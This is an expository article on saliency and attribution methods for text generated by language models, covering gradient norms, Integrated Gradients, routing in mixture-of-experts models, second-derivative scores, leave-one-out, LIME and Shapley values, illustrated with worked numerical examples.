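# Saliency maps for generated text: scoring the importance of earlier tokens for each token a language model writes

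## From one label to a map for every generated token

A saliency map scores each piece of a model's input by how much it mattered to the output. Researchers first made these maps for image classifiers, programs that take a photograph and return one label. They now also make them for language models, the systems behind chatbots, where the pieces are words or fragments of words and the map usually appears as shading over the text. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes someone debugging a summary that contains an invented fact, who needs to know whether the fact came from the source document or from the words the model had already written.

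A classifier makes one prediction per input, while a language model makes a new prediction for every token it writes, and each token then becomes part of the input for the next prediction. The question of which parts of the input mattered must therefore be asked again for each token, and many disagreements about these maps arise from this.

### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Words can be split in odd places. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) mentions that "spending" can be split into "sp" and "ending". Every token in the model's fixed vocabulary has an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the token inside the network. The network transforms these lists through many layers of arithmetic, then assigns each token in the vocabulary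 a logit, a raw score for that token as the next one in the text.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

In Nguyen's example, a model has the prompt "Translate to French: 'The dog is black.'" and has so far written "Le chien est". If the only candidates for the next token were "noir", "brun" and "blanc", with logits of 6, 4 and 3, softmax would give "noir" a probability of about 0.84. A short procedure outside the network then picks either the most likely token or a random one, drawn in proportion to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the end of the text and the model runs again on the longer text, a process called autoregressive generation.

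The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step, where x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the generated tokens:

p(y₁ … y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_{T−1})

Suppose "Le" had a probability of 0.80, "chien" 0.90, "est" 0.95 and "noir" 0.84. The probability of the sentence is their product, about 0.57. Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so people usually add the logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities, instead. Here they are −0.22, −0.11, −0.05 and −0.17, which add up to −0.55.

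### The per-token loop

The classifier version of the map goes back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which used a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. If the score for "dog" were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would measure how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is more complicated, but close to one particular image, a weighted sum approximates it. The weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels, so the paper scores each pixel by the size of its derivative. One backward pass through the network yields the derivatives for every pixel, so the map takes little compute. Each map is specific to one image and one class.

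The same approach extends to generated text if we treat each token the model produces as the "class". The method scores all the earlier tokens for their importance to the new token. We then append that token to the input and repeat the process. In the notation of *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024), an attribution method takes the model, the tokens x₁ … x_{t−1} and the target token x_t, and returns scores s₁ … s_{t−1}, one for each earlier token. An answer of n tokens needs n applications of the method and yields n maps.

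Stacking the maps as rows gives an attribution table. The example below uses invented numbers, treats each word as one token, and leaves out the instruction to translate. Each row is scaled to add up to 1.

| Target token | The | dog | is | black | Le | chien | est |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 | | | |
| chien | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | | |
| est | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 | |
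| noir | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

One corner of the table is blank because a token can't influence one that came before it. Each row is one entry longer than the row above. With a prompt of n tokens and an answer of m tokens, the table holds n × m + m(m − 1)/2 scores. That comes to 22 here, but a 1,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer gives 624,750, too many to read one by one.

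The last row is the interesting one. "Black" has the highest single score for "noir", but the three French words together outweigh it, and both facts are reasonable: "black" supplies the meaning, while "Le chien est" makes an adjective likely at this point. (The split isn't an artefact of made-up numbers, since Nguyen measured 29% of the importance on the model's own tokens in a question-answering test.)

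*Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) includes a real table of this kind. A model translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch and wrote "zijn baan", "his job". In the map for "zijn", the English word "teacher" scores only 0.03, while "leraar", the Dutch word for a male teacher, which the model had written two words earlier, scores 0.13. This suggests that the model chose a male teacher and then matched the pronoun to him, though the table alone can't establish that. The highest score, 0.21, belongs to "her", the word the model mistranslated. The scores have no sign, so a high score shows that a word mattered but not whether it made "zijn" more or less likely.

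The loop also works on text the model didn't write. The model is given the prompt followed by any fixed text, and at each position we record the log-probability it assigns to the next token of that text, even if it would have chosen a different one. This is called teacher forcing, a term borrowed from training, where the model is given the correct text. It lets people explain a saved answer, a human translation or an answer the model failed to give. It also matters for methods that alter the prompt and measure the effect. An altered prompt could lead to a different answer, so these methods need to hold the original answer fixed to compare the same tokens before and after the change.

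### What classification did not have to deal with

A sentiment classifier might have two labels, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens or more at each step, and many of them would do nearly as well as the one it picks. Zhao and Shan ran into this problem when they adapted a classification test to generated text and found that the probability of any single token varied too much to rely on. The explanation for a token may also depend on which alternative you compare it with, so some researchers name a foil, a token the model could have written instead.

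The number of maps is another problem. A gradient map in the style of Simonyan and colleagues takes one backward pass, so an answer of 500 tokens needs 500 passes, each over a longer input than the last. Someone also has to decide which tokens need a map. A reader who wants to know why a model recommended a certain drug probably has no interest in the map for the comma after the drug's name.

Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the tokens after it, whereas a classifier's label is never fed back in. An odd early choice can therefore shape everything that follows, as "leraar" may have done. The map for a late token will show the influence of that choice but not what led to it. To see that, you have to read the table row for the earlier token.

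Finally, generated text often has no single correct answer. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) tested attribution methods on prompts with one right answer, such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", and kept only those the model completed correctly. Its other material included the openings of Wikipedia biographies, which the model had to continue. Many continuations would be acceptable there, so the paper averaged over the ten tokens the model wrote. This is reasonable, but it means the maps explain the model's output whether that output is good or bad.

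### Origins in machine translation

Machine translation was the natural place to begin because its output is a sentence, and people have firm opinions about which source word each translated word comes from.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, explained a translator's output without looking inside the system. They generated around a hundred variants of a source sentence and had the system translate each one. For every word of the original translation, they then fitted a statistical model that predicted whether the word would reappear, based on which source words were still present. This gave a score for every pair of source word and translated word. To check the method, they deliberately introduced a fault. They took about 6,000 English–French pairs with informal French (the kind that uses "tu"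 for "you"), put "However" in front of the English, and trained a translator on these plus a million ordinary pairs. When given "However, you might think this is good", the translator produced "tu". The scores linked "tu" strongly to "However", and when they deleted "However" the translation switched to the formal register.

That method scores only source words. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, also scored the English words already written. They passed relevance backwards through a Chinese–English translator, layer by layer, from a chosen word to everything that fed into it. When the model writes "York" after "in New", the Chinese name of the city and the English word "New" should both get high scores, but a method that scores only source words can't show the influence of "New". They also examined a translation with the repeated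 phrase "the history of the history of the history". For the second "history", one of the most relevant words was the "the" just before it.

Two years later, *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Xu and Koehn, 2019; a different Ding) applied the gradient idea of Simonyan and colleagues to each translated word and tested the maps as word alignments. Human annotators had marked which source word corresponds to which translated word, and the alignment error rate measures how much the maps disagree with those annotations. On English to German with a transformer, the network design that today's language models also use, plain gradients had an error rate of 78.2%. Averaging the gradients over 30 copies of the input with random noise added lowered it to 43.0%. Attention weights, which the model computes to mix information from the source words, had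 been the usual choice for alignments and scored 58.6%.

Those figures come from teacher forcing on human translations, which can make the model follow sentences to which it assigns low probability and may make the scores noisy. When the model translated freely, the error rate of the averaged gradients dropped to 31.0%. Part of that drop may be because automatic tools produced the reference alignments in that setting, and because the model's own translations were more literal and so easier to align. The scores were spread about as widely over the source words in both settings, so teacher forcing seems to have only a modest effect on them, at least for ordinary translations.

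A translation model of this kind has two parts, one that reads the source sentence and one that writes the translation. GPT-style models have only the writing part. The prompt and answer form a single sequence, and the network processes the user's tokens and its own in the same way. Zhao and Shan argued that a method that works well on classifiers may not work well on such models, and compared eight methods on three GPT models and three models from OPT, a similar open family. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues used the same per-token formulation on newer open models (Qwen2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2). The largest model in either comparison has nine billion parameters.

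### What two toolkits return

Inseq and Captum are free Python libraries that run the loop. Inseq, the subject of the paper with the Dutch teacher example, takes many of its methods from Captum. Captum is a more general library, which Miglani and colleagues at Meta extended to text generation.

Inseq, by Sarti and colleagues, generates the answer first and then attributes it step by step, or skips generation if the user supplies a text. In its introductory example, Inseq translates "Hello world, here's the Inseq library!" into French and returns a 13 × 12 × 512 block of scores, covering 13 source tokens, 12 generated tokens and the 512 numbers in each source token's embedding, which the method scores separately. A further step has to combine each set of 512 scores into one before a map can be drawn, and different ways of combining them can give different maps. The example returns no scores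 for the French words. According to Inseq's *Attribution Methods*, the option that includes the generated prefix is off by default, so users of a translation model have to turn it on to see how the model's own earlier words influenced the output.

Captum returns two things, a list of scores for the answer as a whole and a table with one row per generated token. Both cover the prompt only. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a newsletter post, counts 8 × 6 = 48 scores for a prompt of eight tokens and an answer of six: earlier output joins the input at each step, but the method never varies it. (A table with the generated prefix would have 63.)

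The columns needn't be tokens, either. Miglani and colleagues used the prompt "David lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include" with the fixed answer "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". They treated the town as one unit because changing "Palm" alone would produce a town that doesn't exist. "Palm Coast" scored +1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. They describe these scores as effects on the probability of each hobby, but a probability can't rise by more than 1, so the scale must be log-probability, which is Captum's default.

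Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* lists five methods that work by altering the prompt: feature ablation, Shapley values, a sampled version of Shapley values, LIME and Kernel SHAP. The last two score only the full answer and leave the per-token table empty. This limit comes from Captum's implementation. Both methods fit a simple model to the outputs for many altered prompts, and a separate model could be fitted for each token, as Zhao and Shan did with LIME.

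### Faithful or merely plausible

Captum and Inseq will produce a table for any method you select, and the tables will differ. Choosing between them requires a standard for what makes a map good, and two are in use. Faithfulness, as Zhao and Shan use the word, is how accurately the scores reflect the way the model reached its decision. Plausibility is how much sense the scores make to a person. Agreement with human word alignments is essentially a test of plausibility, since annotators know which words correspond in meaning but not what the network did. In the example with the planted "However", a plausible map would link "tu" to "you", but the faithful map links it to "However". The model switches to formal French when "However" is deleted, which supports that link.

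Researchers who agree that a map should be faithful disagree about what its scores should measure. Some define importance as sensitivity, so a token matters if a tiny change in its embedding would change the model's output. Others measure how much the prediction changes when you remove or replace the token. A third group traces information through the network's layers and credits the tokens whose content reaches the point of prediction. Sceptics doubt that any of these maps can establish what a model relied on.

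## Importance as sensitivity: gradient methods

Suppose a model has written "Le chien est" and is about to write "noir". If we nudge the embedding of "black" in the prompt, the logit for "noir" shifts slightly. If we nudge the embedding of "The" by the same amount, the logit probably shifts less. Gradient methods take the size of this shift as the token's importance.

The best argument for gradient methods is that everything they need is already in the model, so nobody has to delete a word, pick a replacement or train a second model to imitate the first. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a known drawback of deletion in images, which is that altering pixels may lower the score only because the network has never seen a picture like the result. Deleting a word from a sentence raises the same doubt. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny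 change, which leaves the input almost exactly as the model read it.

Gradients also take little compute. One backward pass applies the chain rule from the target's logit down to the embeddings and gives the gradients for all the earlier tokens at once. Deleting tokens one at a time from a 1,000-token prompt takes 1,000 further runs of the model.

Finally, gradients depend only on the function the network computes. Two networks that return the same output for every input have the same gradients, however different their layers. Sundararajan and colleagues call this implementation invariance and argue that every attribution method should have it. Some rival methods pass scores back through the layers by special rules, and in one example they give, these methods produce different maps for two equivalent networks.

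### One number per token

The backward pass returns one derivative for each number in a token's embedding. Write x_i for the embedding of token i, f for the score to explain (here the target's logit; a log-probability or probability would give a different map), and g_i for the list of derivatives of f with respect to x_i. The gradient norm is the length of that list:

s_i = ‖g_i‖ = √(g_i1² + g_i2² + … + g_id²)

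*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this number measures the largest shift in the logit that a nudge of a given small length could cause. If the norm is 3, a nudge of length 0.01 can move the logit by at most about 0.03. In one example, a small Llama model predicts that a person is a "liberal", and the highest score falls on "Columbia". For "conservative", it falls on "the South". Like the scores in the Dutch translation table, though, a norm has no sign.

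Input times gradient keeps the sign. It multiplies each number in the embedding by its derivative and adds up the products:

s_i = x_i · g_i = x_i1 g_i1 + x_i2 g_i2 + … + x_id g_id

Gradient times input comes from linear models, where a feature's coefficient times its value is exactly what that feature adds to the output. In a deep network, the product estimates how much the logit would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant as the embedding shrinks.

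The choice between the two can reorder a map. Here are three prompt tokens with invented embeddings of only two numbers each:

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Gradient norm | Products | Signed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | (1, 2) | (2, −1) | 2.24 | 2, −2 | 0 |
| dog | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| is | (2, 0) | (−1, 1) | 1.41 | −2, 0 | −2 |

"Black" has the largest gradient norm and "dog" the smallest, but the signed sum for "black" is zero because its two products cancel. Both scores are correct, since the logit responds strongly when the embedding of "black" moves in certain directions, but not when it shrinks towards zero. Some people take the norm of the products instead of their sum, which again gives "black" the highest score, at 2.83, and discards the sign. A map labelled only "input times gradient" is therefore ambiguous, because the label doesn't specify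 whether the products were summed or their norm was taken.

The signed version suits a choice between two outcomes. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to prompts that ask a model to rate a patient's risk, using the log-odds of HIGH against LOW as the score. A positive value means the token pushed the model towards HIGH, and a negative value means it pushed towards LOW. The paper takes gradients at each layer's internal activations instead of the input embeddings. It presents the maps as illustrations and makes no statistical claim about them.

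### When the slope is zero

A slope measured at one point can badly misrepresent what happened on the way there. Sundararajan and colleagues give a function of a single variable:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function min(x, 1) rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. Moving from x = 0 to x = 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, and since x is the only input, the whole increase is due to x. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is 0, and input times gradient is 2 × 0 = 0. This problem is called saturation. In a language model, it could arise when the evidence for a token is already so strong that a little more or less makes no difference.

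Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, measures the slope at many points instead of one. It starts from a baseline x′, a neutral input, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. The fraction α of the distance covered runs from 0 to 1, and the score of token i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ g_i(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where g_i(…) is the gradient at that point of the path. In the example the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5, and the score is (2 − 0) × 0.5 = 1.

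A computer has to approximate the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. With five steps, the slopes at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the method returns 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 25 steps it returns 0.96. With one step and a baseline of zero, the formula becomes input times gradient, which is therefore the coarsest version of this method.

Integrated Gradients has revealed faults in models. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. "How many" appropriately scored highly for numerical answers, but the scores also showed that the network had learned to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

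### Scores that add up

In the example, the score equals the whole change in the output. This holds in general and is known as completeness:

sum of IG_i over all tokens = f(x) − f(x′)

The proof starts from the rate at which f changes as α grows, which is the sum of (x_i − x′_i) · g_i over all tokens. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in f. Integrating each token's term gives that token's score, so the scores add up to the total change. Scores averaged over several random baselines add up to the output minus the average baseline output, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) derives.

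*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states explicitly that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. An Integrated Gradients score of 3 means that the token accounts for 3 units of the rise in the logit, whereas a gradient norm of 3 is large or small only relative to other norms. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes the scores as a complete accounting of the change. Completeness let Sundararajan and colleagues report that, in a network that predicts whether a molecule is chemically active, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%.

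However, it doesn't determine how to divide the total. For example, when x₁ rises from 0 to 1 and x₂ rises from 0 to 3, the function f = min(x₁, x₂) rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line between these points, x₁ is always smaller, so Integrated Gradients attributes all of the increase to x₁ and none to x₂. The Shapley method, which changes the variables from 0 to their final values one at a time and averages over every order, attributes half to each. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either method seems somewhat subjective.

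### The choice of baseline

Every Integrated Gradients score is a comparison with the baseline. If we move the baseline in the saturation example from 0 to 1, the output no longer changes between baseline and input, and the score drops from 1 to 0.

For images, a black picture is a natural baseline because it is a valid input that shows nothing. Text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend setting every embedding to zero. They admit that this isn't a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings of small norm, so a zero embedding roughly represents an unimportant word. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, also lists padding tokens, mask tokens, the average embedding and random text, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically. Scores measured against no information would probably differ from scores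 measured against typical text, because the two comparisons measure different things.

The original advice was also to choose a baseline where the output is close to zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. This works for a probability but not for a log-probability, which is close to zero only when the model is almost certain of the target. If the model gives 50,000 tokens equal probability at the baseline, each has a log-probability of about −10.8. The scores then add up to the difference between the target's log-probability and −10.8, so a reader has to know the baseline to interpret them.

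### Points on the path that aren't words

An embedding halfway between "black" and zero generally isn't the embedding of any token, whereas an image halfway to black is just a darker image. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, object that the model was trained only on embeddings of real tokens, so its gradients at these in-between points may be poor guides to importance. Nearly all the gradients in the sum come from such points, so the method gives up an attraction of sensitivity, which is that it needs only a tiny change to the real input.

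Their method bends the path so that each intermediate point lies close to a real word, while every number in the embedding still moves steadily from its baseline value to its final value. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) proposes another such path. It uses three measures to test the path on sentiment classification and question answering, and reports better results than existing methods on almost all of them.

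A bent path still satisfies completeness in principle, since the proof works for any smooth path with the same two ends, but it changes how the total is divided among the tokens. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that play identical roles, so a bent path gives up that guarantee in exchange for more realistic points. Even these points have limited realism, because each embedding may lie near some word without the words together forming a sentence.

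Another problem, raised in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023), is that the usual path moves every word towards the baseline at the same time. Halfway along, the whole sentence is half-erased, so the score for "black" partly reflects how the model treats "black" in that altered context. Enguehard's method moves one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. He also suggests using the mask token as the baseline where a model has one, because the model learned in training to treat it as a stand-in for missing text. GPT-style models usually don't have a mask token.

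This repair has an odd consequence. If only token i moves, the completeness argument applies to that token alone, and its signed sum must equal

f(x) − f(x with token i replaced by the baseline)

That score is the effect of replacing the token, which two ordinary runs of the model would give without any gradients. The scores for different tokens also no longer have to add up to the total change. So the most natural way to fix the path, if carried out fully, measures the effect of removing a token rather than the model's sensitivity to it.

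### Networks that switch parts on and off

The proof of completeness assumes that the output changes continuously along the path, but in a mixture-of-experts model it doesn't. Each mixture layer in such a model contains many alternative blocks, called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token through the few that score highest. As the embeddings move along the path, the ranking of the experts can change, which sends the token to a different expert and makes the output jump.

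Gradients don't capture jumps in the output. If an output is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Integrated Gradients therefore gives a total of 0, however many steps it uses, although the output rose by 1.

Nguyen measured how much this matters in OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with seven billion parameters, of which about one billion are active for any token. The model answered 60 questions from Natural Questions, a public question-answering dataset, in up to 16 tokens each, always choosing the most likely token. Nguyen then explained the logit of each generated token, with zero embeddings as the baseline. The completeness error for an answer is

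sum over targets of |sum of scores − (f(x) − f(x′))| / sum over targets of |f(x) − f(x′)|

so 0% is perfect and 100% means that the error is as large as the change to be explained. In one condition the router chose experts afresh at every step of the path. In the other it kept the experts it had chosen for the real input, and only the weights given to those experts could vary.

With fresh choices, the median error was 56% at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. With frozen choices, it fell from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. Freezing gave the lower error on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 of them at 200. The same code gave almost exact answers on a linear model, so a programming error is unlikely to be the explanation. Pilot runs on two other mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, showed the same broad pattern, although the error with frozen choices didn't settle at a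 low level there either.

The comparison is convincing because only the routing changed. It also undermines the usual way of choosing the number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues advised users to check whether the scores add up to the right total and to take more steps if they don't, and found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%. On OLMoE, following this advice by going from 20 steps to 50 would have doubled the error.

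With freezing, though, the gradients away from the real input come from a network slightly different from the one that wrote the answer. An error of 17% also remains, which expert switching can't explain. Too few steps and the low-precision number format in which the model ran may both contribute. Nguyen also tested Steerling, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. One version still had an error of 13% after 2,048 steps. A large error doesn't by itself mean that the ranking of the tokens is wrong, but it does mean that the scores can't be read as shares of the output.

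### Adding second derivatives

If the slope at one point isn't enough, another option is to measure how fast the slope itself changes. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, build this into a score for language models:

score of token i = M_i × (β S_i + γ I_i)

S_i measures curvature, using second derivatives of the target's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding. I_i measures how far the model's predicted distribution shifts when the token is masked. M_i is a weight that traces attention through the layers and is high for tokens whose content reaches the target's position. The two constants, β and γ, are both 0.5 by default. HETA therefore combines sensitivity with removal and information flow. (A related hybrid, Grad-ELLM, from *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*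 (2026), weights attention by the gradient of the next token's logit.)

For 512 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, a full table of second derivatives would have about two million rows and as many columns. HETA estimates the curvature without building this table, by multiplying it by random vectors. The estimator keeps only the second derivatives within a single token's embedding. It leaves out those linking two different tokens, which would capture how "not" changes the effect of "good", even though the paper gives such interactions as a reason for using second derivatives.

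The other reason for using second derivatives is saturation, but this argument is weaker than it looks. Pramanik and colleagues use the function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) at the input (0, 0), where the gradient is zero even though raising x₁ to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of (−1, −1) also gives zero, but the output is 0 at both ends of that path, so there is no change to attribute. Second derivatives don't help here, because they are also zero where a function is flat. Their smooth example, log(1 + e^z), has a similar problem, since its first and second derivatives are both about 0.000045 at z = −10. Second derivatives do help at a minimum where the gradient is zero but the function curves upward in every direction.

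Liu and colleagues measure how far a nudge moves the model's whole predicted distribution. This distance is zero when there is no nudge and can't be negative, so its first derivative there is zero, and they use the curvature instead. The part of the curvature that comes from turning logits into probabilities has an exact formula, so they need only one backward pass. In tests that remove tokens, this method and a related one that tracks the model's confidence significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

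HETA's results depend heavily on the measure. Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, using a task where distracting sentences separate related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". On Soft-NC, which measures how much the prediction shifts when the input is perturbed according to the importance scores, HETA scored 10.3, against 2.05 for the best rival and 1.87 for Integrated Gradients. On a standard deletion test with the same model and task, HETA scored 0.60, a rival called GiLOT scored 0.59 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.52. The paper reports a spread between runs of under 0.04, so HETA's lead over GiLOT may be due to chance.

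Another test joins a piece of a story to a science passage and asks a question about the science. It scales all the scores to add up to 1, then subtracts the story's total from the science passage's total. HETA's scores are never negative, so the result can't exceed 1, but the reported values run from 4.25 to 5.10. Some step must be missing from the description. The science passage also always comes second, closer to the question, which would favour any method that tends to give recent tokens higher scores.

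Removing each component of HETA in turn shows how much the second derivatives contribute. Averaged over four models, the full method placed a token from the true evidence among its top five 86% of the time. This fell to 77% without the curvature term, which uses the second derivatives, to 73% without the masking term, and to 70% without the attention-based weight. The curvature term therefore helps, but less than the other two components.

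### What a map costs

Where plain gradients need one backward pass per generated token, Integrated Gradients needs one per step. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network, which they considered highly nonlinear, and Bau Lab gives 50 to 300 as a typical range for language models. For an answer of 500 tokens:

| Method | Backward passes per target token | For 500 tokens |
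|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, input times gradient | 1 | 500 |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 25,000 |
| Integrated Gradients, 300 steps | 300 | 150,000 |
| Sequential Integrated Gradients, 50 steps, 1,000 earlier tokens | 50,000 | 25 million or more |

The steps along a path don't depend on one another, so a machine with enough memory can run many at once, which takes less time but the same amount of computation. The last row shows the computation needed to integrate separately for each token. The two-run shortcut above avoids most of it.

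HETA's running time is harder to judge. Pramanik and colleagues report 455 seconds for 1,000 examples of 512 tokens on GPT-J, with one target token each. Under half a second per example seems very fast for a procedure that masks each earlier token in turn and reruns a six-billion-parameter model each time. With 2,048 tokens, the total rises to 1,230 seconds, which approximations reduce to 580 with a small loss in quality.

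The amount of computation affects which experiments people run. At 200 steps per token, a 16-token answer takes 3,200 backward passes, and Nguyen cites the compute budget as the reason for using 60 questions in the routing test. Bau Lab advises students to explore with plain gradients and use Integrated Gradients only for the few output tokens they care about.

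## Importance as the effect of removing a token

Removal methods directly compare the model's output with and without a token, the same comparison that Enguehard's repair of Integrated Gradients makes when taken to its logical conclusion. To test whether "black" mattered to "noir", one removes "black" from the prompt, runs the model again and measures how far the probability of "noir" falls.

The best argument for removing a token is that it measures what people usually want to know. Someone who suspects that a phrase in a prompt is leading a model astray wants to know what would happen without the phrase, while a gradient only describes the effect of a tiny change to it. Removal compares two outputs that the model actually produced, so a flat slope can't hide the effect. In the saturation example, taking x from 2 back to 0 correctly shows the output falling by 1. Removal also works when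 a mixture-of-experts model jumps between experts, because nothing has to change smoothly between the two runs.

Many removal methods also work without the model's weights, because they need only the probability of the target token, which a company could return through its public interface. But Mindful Modeler reports that GPT-5 and Claude return no log-probabilities, and that GPT-4 and Gemini return them only for the few most likely tokens. Without log-probabilities, you can still record whether the most likely token changes, but you miss any smaller shift in probability.

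### Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values

The simplest method is leave-one-out occlusion. Write f(x) for the target's probability given the full text (a log-probability works too). The score of token i is

s_i = f(x) − f(x without token i)

A positive score means the token made the target more likely. Scoring a prompt of n tokens takes n + 1 runs of the model. In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) use "occlusion" only for replacing a token with a neutral value and call deleting it "omission", but other papers use "occlusion" for both.

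LIME removes several tokens at a time. It makes many variants of the text, each with a random set of tokens missing, and records the target's probability for each one. It then fits a weighted sum to the results:

f(variant) ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_n z_n

Here z_i is 1 if the variant keeps token i and 0 if it doesn't, and the fitted weight w_i is the token's score. Variants close to the original text usually count for more in the fit.

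Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Start with no tokens and add them one at a time in some order. Each token gets the change in f at the moment it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order:

φ_i = average over orders of [f(tokens before i, and i) − f(tokens before i)]

In any single order, the changes add up to f with all the tokens minus f with none, so their averages over all orders do too. This is the completeness property of Integrated Gradients, with an emptied text as the baseline. Computing the averages exactly takes one model run for every subset of tokens, or 1,048,576 runs for 20 tokens. Libraries therefore sample some of the orders, and Mindful Modeler gives a minimum of a couple of hundred model calls per target token.

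### Two clues for the same word

Suppose a prompt reads "We landed in Japan and changed our money into yen. We were staying in the capital," and the target is "Tokyo". Suppose also that either "Japan" or "yen" is enough to give the answer away, with these invented probabilities:

| Clues in the text | Probability of "Tokyo" |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.1 |
| "Japan" only | 0.9 |
| "yen" only | 0.9 |
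| both | 0.9 |

Leave-one-out removes "Japan" and the probability stays at 0.9, because "yen" is still there. The score for "Japan" is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. "Yen" also scores 0 for the same reason, although removing both clues together would lower the probability by 0.8.

Shapley values catch this. If "Japan" joins first, it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 and gets 0.8, and "yen" then adds nothing. If "yen" joins first, the amounts swap. Each clue averages 0.4, and the two values add up to the full 0.8. (Other tokens don't affect f in this example, so the orders that include them give the same averages.)

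LIME's scores depend on how it weights the variants. If all four count equally, the best fit gives each clue a score of 0.4, but the fit is poor, predicting a probability of 0.3 with neither clue and 1.1 with both. If the variant with neither clue gets almost no weight, because it is furthest from the original, both scores shrink towards 0. Redundancy is one of Pramanik and colleagues' objections to ContextCite, which scores whole sentences of the prompt by fitting a similar sum.

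It would be a mistake to conclude that Shapley values are simply better. Change the rule so that the probability is 0.9 only when both clues are present and 0.1 otherwise:

| Rule | Leave-one-out scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Either clue is enough | 0 and 0 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Both clues are needed | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.4 |

The Shapley values are the same under both rules, so they can't show whether deleting one clue would change the answer. Leave-one-out scores do show this, but they add up to 0 under one rule and 1.6 under the other, when the real change is 0.8. Removing tokens in pairs would distinguish the two rules, but a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs.

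Real prompts often repeat information. A name comes up five times, or an instruction appears at the top and again at the bottom. A leave-one-out map with no strong scores may therefore mean either that nothing in the prompt mattered or that something that mattered appeared more than once.

### What goes in the gap

Something has to happen to the text where the token was, and each option measures something different.

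Deleting "Japan" leaves "We landed in and changed our money", so the fall in probability may partly reflect broken grammar. Deletion also moves every later token one place to the left. Replacing the token with a zero vector keeps the positions, but zero vectors don't appear in training. An end-of-sequence token does, but developers often use it to separate unrelated documents, so in the middle of a sentence it may lead the model to discount everything before it. The score for "Japan" would then include the effect of losing "We landed in" as well.

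Replacing a token with another word keeps the text fluent, but the score then depends on the replacement. Replacing "Japan" with "Italy" would probably lower the probability of "Tokyo", while replacing it with "Osaka" would hardly change it, since the capital is still Tokyo. Captum's documentation replaces place names with other place names, and Mindful Modeler points out that this avoids implausible sentences but changes what the scores mean.

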